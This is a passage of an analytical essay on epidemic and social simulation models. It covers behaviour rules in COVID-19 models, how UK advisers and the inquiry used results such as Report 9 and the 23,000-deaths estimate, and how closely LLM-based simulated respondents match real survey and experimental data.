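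Gozzi and colleagues asked which kind of behaviour rule works best. All three of their models include behaviour, so their study doesn't test whether including it helps. The first uses Google's movement data. The second moves susceptible people into a cautious group as reported deaths rise and lets them return later. The third lowers everyone's risk of infection using a formula based on daily and cumulative deaths. The team fitted each model to weekly deaths in the first wave in nine places, from London to Jakarta, and then made repeated four-week forecasts.

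The statistical comparison, which penalised extra parameters, favoured the movement model in five places and the cautious-group model in four. To assess the forecasts, Gozzi and colleagues divided each model's weighted interval score by that of a forecast of no change, so a value below 1 is an improvement. The median was 0.64 for the cautious-group model, 0.67 for the movement model and 0.83 for the formula. The cautious-group model beat the no-change forecast nearly 70% of the time. It is impressive that this model, which used no behavioural data, could match the movement model, which used Google's records. However, the forecasts relied on death counts that officials had since corrected, which a team working in 2020 would not have had.

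The models disagreed much more about the virus, though not in every city. Their estimates of R0 were close in London, between 2.4 and 2.8, but in Santiago the movement model gave 4.2 and the cautious-group model 1.87, even though their typical errors in fitting deaths were almost identical. A government would have to block 76% of transmission to stop the epidemic under the first Santiago estimate, but only 47% under the second. None of the three models separates voluntary caution from obedience to orders. They may help a hospital plan for next month, but a minister can't use them to predict what would happen if the government lifted an order and people stayed careful anyway.

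### Agents with needs and values

ASSOCC (Agent-based Social Simulation of the Coronavirus Crisis) went much further in representing why people act. A team led by Frank Dignum of Umeå University in Sweden built it in 2020. Each agent has needs, such as food, sleep, income, safety, company and a wish to follow the rules. Each need drains slowly, like a tank, and certain activities refill it. The agent picks the activity that best serves its most pressing needs, and its values, such as tradition or independence, affect how much each need counts. An agent who has spent weeks alone may break a lockdown to see friends, and one who is short of money may go to work while ill.

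Modellers who use fixed compliance rates can't study such conflicts, because they have already decided the result. ASSOCC also gives researchers more to check, because it generates a pattern of who breaks the rules, when, and why. Survey results could contradict that pattern even if the epidemic curve looked right.

ASSOCC's needs-based agents depend on many quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose an agent leaves home on the tenth day of a lockdown. Its need for company might grow by 5 points a day, with the agent going out at 50 points. Or the need might grow by 2 points a day, with the agent going out at 20 because it is less afraid of the virus. Both versions match the observation. But if a health campaign raises the threshold by 10 points, the first agent stays in until day 12 and the second until day 15. Agents with many needs allow many more such combinations, and we can't tell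 from daily deaths which is right. ASSOCC also typically simulated only about a thousand people, which made its curves hard to compare with national figures. It is better suited to finding side effects that a policymaker has overlooked than to estimating their size. Simulations in which a language model makes the agents' choices have a similar aim.

### Are good inputs and calibration enough?

Some philosophers of science think the simpler ABMs already had enough empirical support. Maziarz and Zach (2020), in *Agent-based modeling for SARS-CoV-2 epidemic prediction and intervention assessment*, defend AceMod, an Australian model with more than 24 million agents whose ages, households and workplaces follow the 2016 census. They point out that randomised trials of lockdowns seemed infeasible and good observational studies were scarce. AceMod's developers took their assumptions and the agents'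 rules from empirical results, then calibrated the model against benchmark figures. Maziarz and Zach conclude that the best epidemic ABMs represent the actual mechanisms. They think such models provide evidence of how a measure works and evidence that it makes a difference, in the real country as well as the simulated one.

The argument is convincing for the parts of the model that the data describe. A census records who lives with whom, and studies of patients show how long they are infectious. Neither shows how many Australians will stay at home when the government asks them to. Calibration to the early epidemic doesn't help, since those figures come from before most people had changed their behaviour. Squazzoni, Polhill and colleagues made a similar objection in March 2020 in *Computational Models that Matter During a Global Pandemic Outbreak*. They called AceMod better calibrated than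 earlier models but noted that its agents change state at random with set probabilities and do not react to events.

AceMod's developers assumed several levels of compliance with social distancing and reported that the outcome changed sharply between 70% and 80%. That is a useful answer to how much compliance Australia needed, but showing that a real order would work also requires evidence that the order would achieve 80% compliance, which the model can't provide. Maziarz and Zach's defence therefore holds for how the virus spreads when people behave as specified, but not for the effect of a policy when people decide for themselves whether to comply.

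### Projections that change the outcome

People may respond to a model's results as well as to the virus. The epidemiologist Alessandro Vespignani told Northeastern University (2025) that weather forecasters don't have this problem: "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway." In an epidemic, the virus spreads differently if everybody takes precautions.

van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, describe three ways in which Report 9 may have changed the epidemic it described. It may have influenced scientific advisers, ministers and the public. When ministers respond by imposing measures, a projection without measures simply no longer applies. The effect on the public, for which van Basshuysen and colleagues admit the evidence is more speculative, is harder to deal with. One of CovidSim's most influential inputs was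 how far distancing would reduce contacts. If frightening graphs persuaded people to keep their distance more strictly, then publishing the results made that input wrong.

A forecast can turn out wrong because people react to it. Suppose 1,000 people will die next month if nobody publishes a forecast, and a published forecast of F deaths makes people careful enough to reduce the number to 1,000/(1 + F/500). If a team forecasts 1,000 deaths, about 333 people will die. If it then corrects its forecast to 333 in the same situation, about 600 will die. Only a forecast of 500 comes true, because 1,000/(1 + 500/500) = 500. To find that number, the team has to know how strongly people respond to forecasts, which is even harder to measure than how they respond to deaths.

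Publishing a forecast can also help make it come true. If officials publish a projection in which few people follow the rules, some readers may decide there is no point in following them.

Both effects make validation harder. If the team publishes a forecast of 1,000 deaths and 333 people die, it can't tell from the death count whether its model was right about an uninformed public or three times too high. If it has measured people's contacts, it can rerun the model with those measurements. But the measurements replace the behaviour rule, so the rerun tests only the part of the model that turns contacts into deaths.

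van Basshuysen and colleagues propose judging a model partly by whether it changed the epidemic for the better. They compare it to a doctor who warns a smoker of a heart attack that then never happens, and whom nobody would call incompetent for that. They add that modellers should not build or choose models for their persuasive effect. That restriction is necessary, since a badly exaggerated projection could have frightened people into the same precautions, and its influence would be no evidence that it was accurate.

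## How did governments use the models?

In Britain, a model's results usually passed through two committees and two senior advisers before they reached ministers. The results got shorter at each step, and the public often heard only a number or a phrase. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry has published statements from many of the people involved, so we can trace particular results and see what was left out.

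### From model run to minister

University teams ran the models and sent their papers to SPI-M-O, the emergency version of a standing committee on modelling infectious diseases. Some members had long experience of this work. Edmunds (2023) says in *First Witness Statement of Professor John Edmunds* that he became involved in British pandemic planning in the mid-2000s. SPI-M-O summarised the papers in a consensus statement for SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which also drew on many other fields. SAGE's chairs, Patrick Vallance (the government's chief scientific adviser) and Chris Whitty (England's chief medical officer), then advised ministers. Ferguson says that he never met or corresponded with a minister during the pandemic.

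In *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) denies that SAGE suffered from groupthink, but he can see why its minutes, which emphasised agreement more than differences of view, gave that impression. He remembers the meeting of 13 March 2020 as sometimes tense and heated, but the minutes give little sign of it.

Other results changed meaning before they reached ministers. By late February, Ferguson thought about 1% of infected people would probably die. SAGE adopted 1% as its "reasonable worst case", a term that British planners use for a severe scenario they don't expect to happen. On 3 March, SAGE recorded in its minutes that the real figure would probably be lower. Later studies estimated it at about 1% for the first wave. Ferguson suspects that the label encouraged officials to expect something milder and so delayed the response.

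The advisers also toned down their own message. SAGE's chairs and secretariat repeatedly told participants that their role was to give scientific rather than policy advice. Ferguson says he therefore expressed his worries about the slow pace of planning only "in measured terms" until the week of 9 March.

The modellers also lacked information from the government. Ferguson says SAGE had little idea of what the government was trying to achieve, and the inquiry's *Module 2 Report* also criticises the lack of clear objectives. This affected what the modellers worked on. When Imperial presented its simulations of strict measures on 25 February, Whitty worried that such measures would push the epidemic into the autumn or winter, when hospitals are busiest. For the next two weeks, SAGE asked mainly for ways to flatten the peak without causing a second one.

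A government that wants to flatten the peak should wait until perhaps a month before it, because measures that start too early only postpone the epidemic, whereas one that wants to suppress the virus should act as soon as possible. Ferguson says that everything SAGE discussed about timing before 13 March assumed the aim was to flatten the peak. The advice may have been sound for that aim, but it was wrong for suppression, which the government adopted days later.

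SPI-M-O also had little contact at first with SPI-B, SAGE's group of behavioural scientists. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) quotes SPI-M-O's co-chair, Graham Medley, as calling the links "non-existent initially". The modellers therefore had no established way to ask SPI-B about their compliance assumptions, which strongly affected the models' results. Asking might not have helped much, since Ferguson considers SPI-B's conclusions to have been just as uncertain as the modelling.

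### Combining independent groups, and waiting for them

Ferguson says no other country involved as many modelling groups as the UK did through SPI-M-O. But he also says only Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had well-developed models of COVID-19 control measures in the early months. Leon Danon of the University of Exeter told the inquiry that these two groups dominated SPI-M-O's early work. So the cross-check on CovidSim in March 2020 came largely from one other team, which used many of the same planning assumptions.

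Later, more groups contributed, and statisticians combined their estimates of R into a published range. *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number* (Maishman, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows for real differences between the models as well as each model's own margin of error. It normally gives more weight to estimates with small margins of error, but Maishman and colleagues preferred equal weights because a model can look precise by leaving out sources of uncertainty. Suppose three models estimate R at 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, with standard errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10. Weighting them purely by precision gives about 0.78, while equal weighting gives 0.85. The overconfident models in the US Scenario Modeling Hub suggest this was a sensible precaution.

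Ferguson criticised SPI-M-O and SAGE for waiting too long for several groups to produce comparable estimates. His main example is the fatality estimate. Imperial published its first one on 11 February, but SPI-M-O didn't report an estimate in a consensus statement until after 1 March, and the 1% figure was finally approved for planning between 3 and 10 March. He later estimated that the British epidemic was doubling about every four days in mid-March. At that rate, each week of delay more than triples daily infections.

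SAGE had reason to be cautious, because Imperial's estimate was very uncertain in February. Ferguson thinks SAGE was waiting for that uncertainty to fall. But figures the committ ​ee agreed on could still be wrong. On 4 February, SAGE noted that countries outside China were perhaps detecting one case in four, which Ferguson now calls highly optimistic. The committees could have passed on Imperial's estimate at once, labelled as one team's work, while other groups checked it. Ferguson also suggests preparing for a range of severities from the start and narrowing it as data arrive, so that planning doesn't have to wait for a single agreed figure.

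### How much did Report 9 change in March 2020?

Many people credit Report 9 with changing British policy. At the end of March 2020, Squazzoni and colleagues wrote that the British government had hesitated, then quickly endorsed the report's results, and that the report had also influenced the US administration and alerted the French one. Ferguson's evidence suggests that the published report played a smaller role in Britain.

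| Date in March 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | SAGE considers Imperial and London School models of mitigation, which reach similar conclusions |
| 10 | Ferguson asks Downing Street officials if they know what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like |
| 13 | NHS England tells SAGE that hospitals could not cope under any of the mitigation scenarios |
| 15 | Senior ministers see Imperial's slides comparing mitigation and suppression, as Ferguson understands it |
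| 16 | SAGE advises stricter measures, the government announces voluntary ones, and Imperial publishes Report 9 at 5 pm |
| 18 | The government announces that schools will close |
| 23 | The government announces a lockdown |

Ferguson says that the UK had in effect chosen suppression the day before Report 9 called it the only viable strategy. He attributes SAGE's change of advice on 16 March to the government's decision that overwhelmed hospitals were unacceptable, and to early data from intensive care units suggesting that the epidemic was further advanced than anyone had thought.

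The hospital data were poor until then. A list of 745 cases shared with modellers on 13 March gave the travel history of only 224, and didn't record whether any of the cases reported since 9 March were in hospital. Ferguson and others pieced together what they had and found that the number of hospital patients with no link to travel had risen fivefold between 6 and 11 March. This rise was enough to show, without a transmission model, that the virus was spreading widely in Britain.

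Models were still essential for estimating how many patients would need beds in the following weeks, but both teams had made these projections before Report 9. According to a summary paper for the 3 March meeting, demand would greatly exceed supply in the reasonable worst case, whatever the mitigation measures achieved. Ten days later, NHS England confirmed on the record what this meant for hospitals. Ministers would therefore probably have faced much the same choice in mid-March without CovidSim.

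Ferguson is describing his own influence, and he wasn't in the room with ministers, so we can't tell from his account alone what persuaded them. The dates do support part of it, because a report published on the afternoon of 16 March can't have caused the discussions of the previous three days. Ministers apparently saw slides from the same Imperial programme of work on 15 March, and those could have mattered much more. The report's publication may also have affected the public and other governments in ways that the British committee papers wouldn't show.

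Report 9 called suppression "viable", which seems to contradict SAGE's unanimous agreement on 13 March that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Ferguson explains that "viable" meant able to keep patients within the NHS's capacity, by then a stated aim of the government, and that Report 9 also predicted further peaks. The two statements are compatible, but the public could see this only if they knew that "viable" depended on a political aim.

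### An earlier warning: foot-and-mouth disease

British modellers had faced similar criticism after the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. The government ordered animals on infected farms to be slaughtered within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48, even if they showed no signs of disease. Several modelling teams had advised that killing infected animals alone would not be fast enough. Ferguson belonged to one team, and another used a model that represented each farm individually.

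Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, argue that unvalidated models drove this policy. They estimate that the epidemic and its control killed about ten million animals. They also argue that new infections had peaked before the cull of neighbouring farms could have had much effect, so the later decline doesn't show that the cull worked.

Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson (2001) defended their modelling in *Transmission intensity and impact of control policies on the foot and mouth epidemic in Great Britain*. They concluded that extended culling was essential for controlling the epidemic, and that applying the best measures rigorously would have made it much smaller. These are counterfactual estimates from the kind of model whose reliability was in dispute. They can't answer the complaint that nobody had validated the models before the government acted.

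Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008) tested a farm-by-farm model more directly in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*. The model correctly identified only 5% to 15% of the farms that reported infection, but two runs of the same model agreed with each other about as little, because chance plays such a large part in which farms catch the disease. Tildesley and colleagues concluded that the model represented the spread of the disease reliably. Compared with the agreement between runs, the model did worse at predicting which farms officials would cull, which they attributed to the difficulty of predicting human responses. Their argument is reasonable for disease transmission, but the test came seven years after the slaughter and doesn't show that culling neighbouring farms was necessary.

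### The 23,000 deaths

The clearest documented case of a result changing on its way to the public is the estimate of how many deaths an earlier first lockdown would have prevented. In November 2025, the inquiry published its report on political decision-making. According to the executive summary, modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week before the actual one, would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

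The estimate came from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*. They used a compartmental model, not an agent-based one, with separate age groups, care homes and stages of hospital treatment, and fitted it to data from each region of England. They estimated that acting a week earlier could have reduced deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. Subtracting that range from 48,600 gives about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths prevented.

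The estimate lost its range first, and then its cautious wording. The body of the inquiry's report says it is "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented 23,000 deaths, but the summary says "established" and "would have". Hallett's spoken statement fell between the two, saying that the evidence "suggests" the reduction. On the same day, NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025) presented the estimate as a fact, while the headline of The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) said an earlier lockdown "may have saved" that many lives.

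In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the UK's official statistics, objected to the summary in a letter to the inquiry. The office said the wording overstated confidence in the 48% figure and could mislead the public. It did not question the inquiry's conclusions about when to lock down.

The letter also raised a more basic problem. The summary attributed the whole effect to the lockdown of 23 March, but the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Ferguson confirmed this when the regulator asked him what the model assumed. The regulator acknowledged that Knock and colleagues had not stated this assumption explicitly.

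The number of deaths an earlier lockdown would prevent depends on whether the voluntary measures also start earlier. Suppose that 100 people a day are catching the virus on 9 March, and that daily infections triple in a week without measures but double in a week under voluntary ones. In the real sequence, daily infections reach 300 on 16 March, when the voluntary measures start, and 600 on 23 March, when the lockdown starts. If both steps come a week earlier, the voluntary measures start at 100 daily infections and the lockdown at 200. If only the lockdown comes earlier, it starts at 300. If deaths in the rest of the wave are roughly proportional to daily infections at the start of the lockdown, moving both steps prevents two thirds of them, while moving only the lockdown prevents half.

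These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is fairly clear. If the voluntary measures slowed the epidemic at all, bringing forward only the lockdown would have prevented fewer deaths than bringing forward both. The distinction also matters for Hallett's suggestion that a mandatory lockdown might conceivably have been unnecessary if the measures of 16 March had come sooner. The 23,000 figure includes the benefit of bringing those measures forward, so we can't tell from it how much the lockdown itself would have added.

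The inquiry's secretary replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He conceded that "established" was "too definitive" and blamed condensing an 800-page report into a short summary. But he stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, because it rested on all the written and oral evidence and not on one model. He also said that learning about the voluntary measures "does not change the position", since the paper had not made the assumption clear.

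Connah is right that the general conclusion doesn't depend on this model. While infections are multiplying, almost any model will show fewer deaths in the first wave if effective measures start sooner. A separate study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used reported cases to estimate that starting the measures a week earlier would have led to about 34,000 fewer deaths. Both studies estimate fewer deaths, but their figures differ by 11,000. Connah's last point is weaker, because although the paper's lack of clarity explains the mistake, the number is still for a different policy from the one in the summary.

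### Did leaders trust the models too much?

In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, the philosophers Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant (2020) argue that a government needs a strong justification for taking away basic freedoms, with good evidence that the restrictions will work and do more good than harm. They accept that a lockdown could meet this standard in theory. They argue that leaders in spring 2020 did not meet it, because the projections were inadequate, epidemiologists' estimates were biased, and there was too little evidence about what lockdowns achieve and what harm they do.

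van Basshuysen and White (2021) replied in *Were Lockdowns Justified?* They examined the factual claims behind this argument and found none of them sufficiently supported. They did not conclude that lockdowns were justified. In their view, nobody had yet given a convincing answer either way.

Much of the dispute is about which choices a government must justify. If it must justify every restriction before imposing it, weak evidence on both sides counts against a lockdown. If it must also justify letting an epidemic spread, the same weak evidence doesn't favour either choice. Ferguson testified that officials and scientists never formally compared the consequences of overreacting with those of underreacting. That supports the charge that leaders did not do the work needed to justify a lockdown, but they also had not done the work needed to justify waiting.

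Some claims also had stronger evidence than others. The prediction that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals was fairly secure. Ferguson says it would have held even if only 0.3% of infections had been fatal, a third of the rate in Report 9. By the third week of February, case numbers from China's epidemic, rather than a simulation, had persuaded him that strict measures could bring R below 1. Winsberg and colleagues make a stronger case about costs. CovidSim calculated infections, hospital demand and deaths, so it could not estimate lost schooling or lost income.

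British institutions trusted models too little at some times and too much at others. In early March, officials trusted them too little. Ferguson felt that they were treating the projections as unlikely, although two teams had reached similar results. The inquiry's summary made the opposite mistake in 2025 when it presented the 23,000 estimate as established fact. A government can also rely on the wrong output of a good model, for example by using advice on when to flatten a peak to decide when to suppress an epidemic. The summary made this kind of error too, because it attached the 23,000 figure to the wrong policy.

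The remedies differ and can conflict. Wider ranges and stronger caveats would have improved the inquiry's summary, but in early March 2020, more caveats on the fatality estimate might have made officials even slower to act. Neither wider ranges nor stronger caveats help a reader who takes a correct number as the answer to a different question. That reader needs to see the number with the question it answers, for example "deaths prevented if both the voluntary measures and the lockdown had started a week earlier".

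### What the calls for reform asked for

Squazzoni and colleagues addressed both modellers and governments. They asked modellers to be more open and rigorous and to share their models, and they asked organisations that hold data to release it faster while still handling it responsibly. They were particularly concerned about teams that make predictions with models built to explain or illustrate something. They also expected some politicians to blame scientists if a decision turned out badly. Hallett later found that the slogan "following the science" had given the false impression that decisions rested on SAGE's advice alone, and that some experts had suffered abuse and threats as a result.

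*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about how people use numbers from models. It asks modellers to test how far their results depend on their assumptions, and to avoid adding complexity that makes a model look more accurate than it is. It also asks them to be open about the interests and values that shape a model, to consider the harm a misleadingly precise number can do, and to admit what they don't know, even when a politician wants a figure.

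Some of these proposals would have helped in 2020. A fuller test of Report 9's assumptions would have shown ministers how uncertain its suppression figures were, and earlier hospital data might have revealed sooner how far the epidemic had advanced. The proposals would have helped less with the estimate of 23,000 deaths, because Knock and colleagues had already published a wide range, which the inquiry's summary left out.

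The official reforms deal mostly with publication and procedure. SAGE did not start publishing its advice until 29 May 2020. In its response to the inquiry, the UK Government (2026) cites guidance that SAGE's papers and minutes will be published "as and when appropriate" in future emergencies, and reserves the right to withhold advice if releasing it could cause harm. The inquiry has introduced stronger checks on the statistics in its summaries. Publishing more papers would not have been enough to catch the inquiry's mistake about the voluntary measures, because the relevant paper had been public for years. The regulator found the mistake by asking one of the modellers what assumptions the model used.

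## How closely do LLM agents match real people?

An LLM agent is a simulated person whose answers or actions come from a large language model (LLM). Nobody has written down rules for its behaviour, so its assumptions are harder to examine than those of the epidemic models. The main way to check one is to ask it and real people the same questions and compare the answers. LLM agents often come close to people's average answers and get the direction of experimental effects right. They are much worse at matching particular people, and they resemble one another more than real people do.

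### One agent, one decision

To build an agent, a researcher starts with a persona, a text that describes the person. It may be a line of demographic facts, a paragraph the person wrote, answers to hundreds of survey questions or the transcript of an interview. The agent may also have a memory, a record of what it has said or done. A program combines the persona, any memory, a description of the situation and a question into a prompt and sends it to the LLM, which returns an answer or an action.

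Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built agents of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and views, producing a transcript of about 6,500 words. In one example, a participant mentions being enrolled in school, and a survey question asks whether they have a supervisor at work. The program sends the LLM the transcript and the question, with an instruction to imitate the participant. The transcript doesn't contain the answer, but the LLM can infer that a full-time student is unlikely to have a job, so the agent answers no.

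That is a sensible guess, though it would be wrong for a student who works at weekends. In an ordinary ABM, a modeller who doubts a compliance rate can look it up and change it. LLM agents have no such number for how much being a student lowers the chance of having a job.

Agents that only answer questions need little memory, but agents that interact have to keep track of whom they met and what they heard. *Generative Agents* (2023), an early example of the interacting kind, put 25 agents in a virtual town and tested whether news of a Valentine's Day party had spread between them. Most comparisons with real people use agents that answer alone, because each answer can be checked against a human's survey answer.

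### How well do agents match individuals?

Park and colleagues' participants also answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played five economic games for real money. They repeated both two weeks later. The study first appeared in 2024, when its best-known result was that the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants' own second answers. The current version reruns the agents with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares them with simpler methods.

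| Source of the predicted answer | Share of GSS answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing the best agents' 72.8% by 79.5% gives a relative accuracy of 92%. This is less impressive than it looks, because giving everybody the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale. The interviews still helped a great deal. Agents given only demographic facts, the cheap and common kind, barely beat the most common answer.

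The agents did worse at predicting people's choices in economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents with the most information were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for simply predicting the average choice for everybody. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. That matters for policy simulations, which usually need to predict what people will do.

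Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. A digital twin is an agent that imitates a particular real person, and theirs had each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The team then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The topics ranged from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. The main runs used GPT-4.1, and the team measured accuracy as

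1 − (average gap between person and twin) / (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Agents with only demographic facts scored 0.746, the LLM with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. So using 500 answers per person instead of demographic facts alone added almost nothing to accuracy. It did help somewhat in telling people apart, raising the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' from 0.145 to 0.20. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

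The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The GSS covers lasting attitudes of the kind people discuss in a long interview, and Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about things their twins had no direct information on. They also point out that the 2024 study calculated its correlations across questions for each person. Some statements get stronger agreement than others from nearly everybody, so an agent can do well on that measure with little information about the individual.

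Peng and colleagues found that the twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to keep whichever option is preselected) in a classic experiment but none in a new one. This suggests data leakage, meaning that the LLM's training data already included the classic experiment's results.

### Right on average, wrong about people

Suppose five people rate a policy 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and their five agents all answer 4. The agents' average rating is exactly right, but their individual answers are off by an average of 2 points and show none of the wide disagreement among the people. The agents still score 0.67 on the accuracy formula above.

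Errors can also cancel between groups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that the polling company's first simulated survey came within four points of real results for the whole population on familiar political questions. For subgroups the error averaged 10 points, and for the smallest it reached 30. Similarly, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that agents partly reproduced the differences between countries in the European Social Survey but gave almost no information about individuals. A simple regional average of survey data predicted the country results better than the agents did.

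One of the most consistent findings is that LLM agents vary less than real people. Peng and colleagues' digital twins varied less than their human counterparts on 154 of 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, agents given demographic facts had 70% of the human standard deviation, and adding interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared agents with Singaporeans who answered the World Values Survey. The agents varied less on every question and had only about 24% of the human variance.

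*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers an explanation. An LLM may correctly estimate that 60% of a group would say yes. But if a researcher asks it to answer as one member of the group, it tends to say yes nearly every time, so a hundred agents with the same persona may all say yes. For some questions, the LLM's top answer was over a million times as likely as its second. Raising the setting that controls randomness didn't solve the problem.

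A researcher can instead ask the LLM what percentage of people would give each answer, then draw the agents' answers at random in those proportions. That restores the spread of answers to each question, but the agents may still combine answers in ways that real people don't. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tests for this with 100 survey questions. For each real person, it compares the distance to the most similar agent with the distance to the most similar other person. The score is the ratio of the two distances, taken at the 95th percentile to reflect the people whom the agents represent worst. A score of 1 means that the agents cover the population as well as a second human sample would.

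Six LLMs scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey, where lower is better. A crude program that drew each answer separately from the human percentages scored 1.16, even though it could produce a devout churchgoer who thinks religion is unimportant. The program had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko gave it the real percentages. Their main tests also used mostly small models with little or no reasoning, and some larger models matched or beat the program. None of the LLMs matched the 1.04 scored by a statistical model that also used the correlations between pairs of answers.

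The loss of variety could change policy advice. In the earlier example of models A and B, a compliance campaign worked only if some people were ignoring the rules. If LLM agents all gave the typical answer, a country where some people ignore the rules would look like one where everybody partly complies, and a minister would cancel a campaign that could have ended the epidemic.

Errors in the simulated differences between groups have no simple correction, either. Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Their chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. A Verasight test on voting in 2026 instead found that the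 simulated differences were too small, though mostly in the right direction.

### Predicting the results of experiments

LLMs have done better at predicting the results of experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a typical survey experiment, some people read one message, others read a different one or none, and researchers compare the groups' average answers. The team had GPT-4 simulate the participants in each condition. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, predicting them at least as well as human forecasters did.

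The published version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. Its correlations stayed high for studies not published or posted before the model's training data ended, so leakage can't explain the whole result. Correlations were lower for a second set of 606 effects from 15 very large studies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments, which improved the predicted distributions of answers in entirely new studies by 36%.

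Agents can be poor copies of individuals and still predict effects well, because an effect is the difference between two groups' averages. If the agents are 10 points too favourable to a policy in both groups, the error disappears when a researcher subtracts one average from the other.

The size of the effects is less reliable. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best agents' effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones but were typically 4.9 times too large. This is partly because the agents' answers vary too little, and the usual measure of effect size divides by the standard deviation. A charity choosing between ten appeals could still use such predictions to pick the most promising. But a researcher who planned a trial around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit only about 1/24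 of the people needed, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

These experiments also mostly measure what people say after reading something. An accurate prediction of how a message changes people's stated willingness to stay at home doesn't show how many will stay at home in the third week of a lockdown.

### A test on the 2026 Senate elections

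Elections give simulated polls a clear test if researchers save their predictions beforehand. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) fixed its forecasts for 14 competitive races five weeks before election day. The team created 1,000 personas for each state and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each persona would vote.

The simulated polls missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points (as a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight). Averages of real polls on the same day missed by 6.4. The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners and the real polls 10. Both were too favourable to Republicans, the simulation by 5.7 points and the real polls by 3.8.

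Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races that moved together in one election can't establish how large the gap usually is. Human polls also did badly that year. Rothschild (2026) reported in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* that they predicted a Democratic wave but underestimated its size. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) compared five pollsters' final surveys in six close races and found average errors from 2.1 to 7.2 points. Those surveys were more recent than Verasight's forecasts, and Stevenson measured error differently, but the range shows how much the choice of human poll matters.

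The simulation wasn't independent of human data either. Verasight adjusted its personas to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on party loyalty in 2026. The simulation's largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose choices are hard to predict from party loyalty and past votes.

### What the companies claim

Simile, a company in Palo Alto, sells surveys of "agentic twins" to businesses that want to test products and messages. It raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Its clients include Deloitte and CVS Health, a pharmacy chain that used 400,000 twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims 85% to 99% accuracy and hopes eventually to model all eight billion people.

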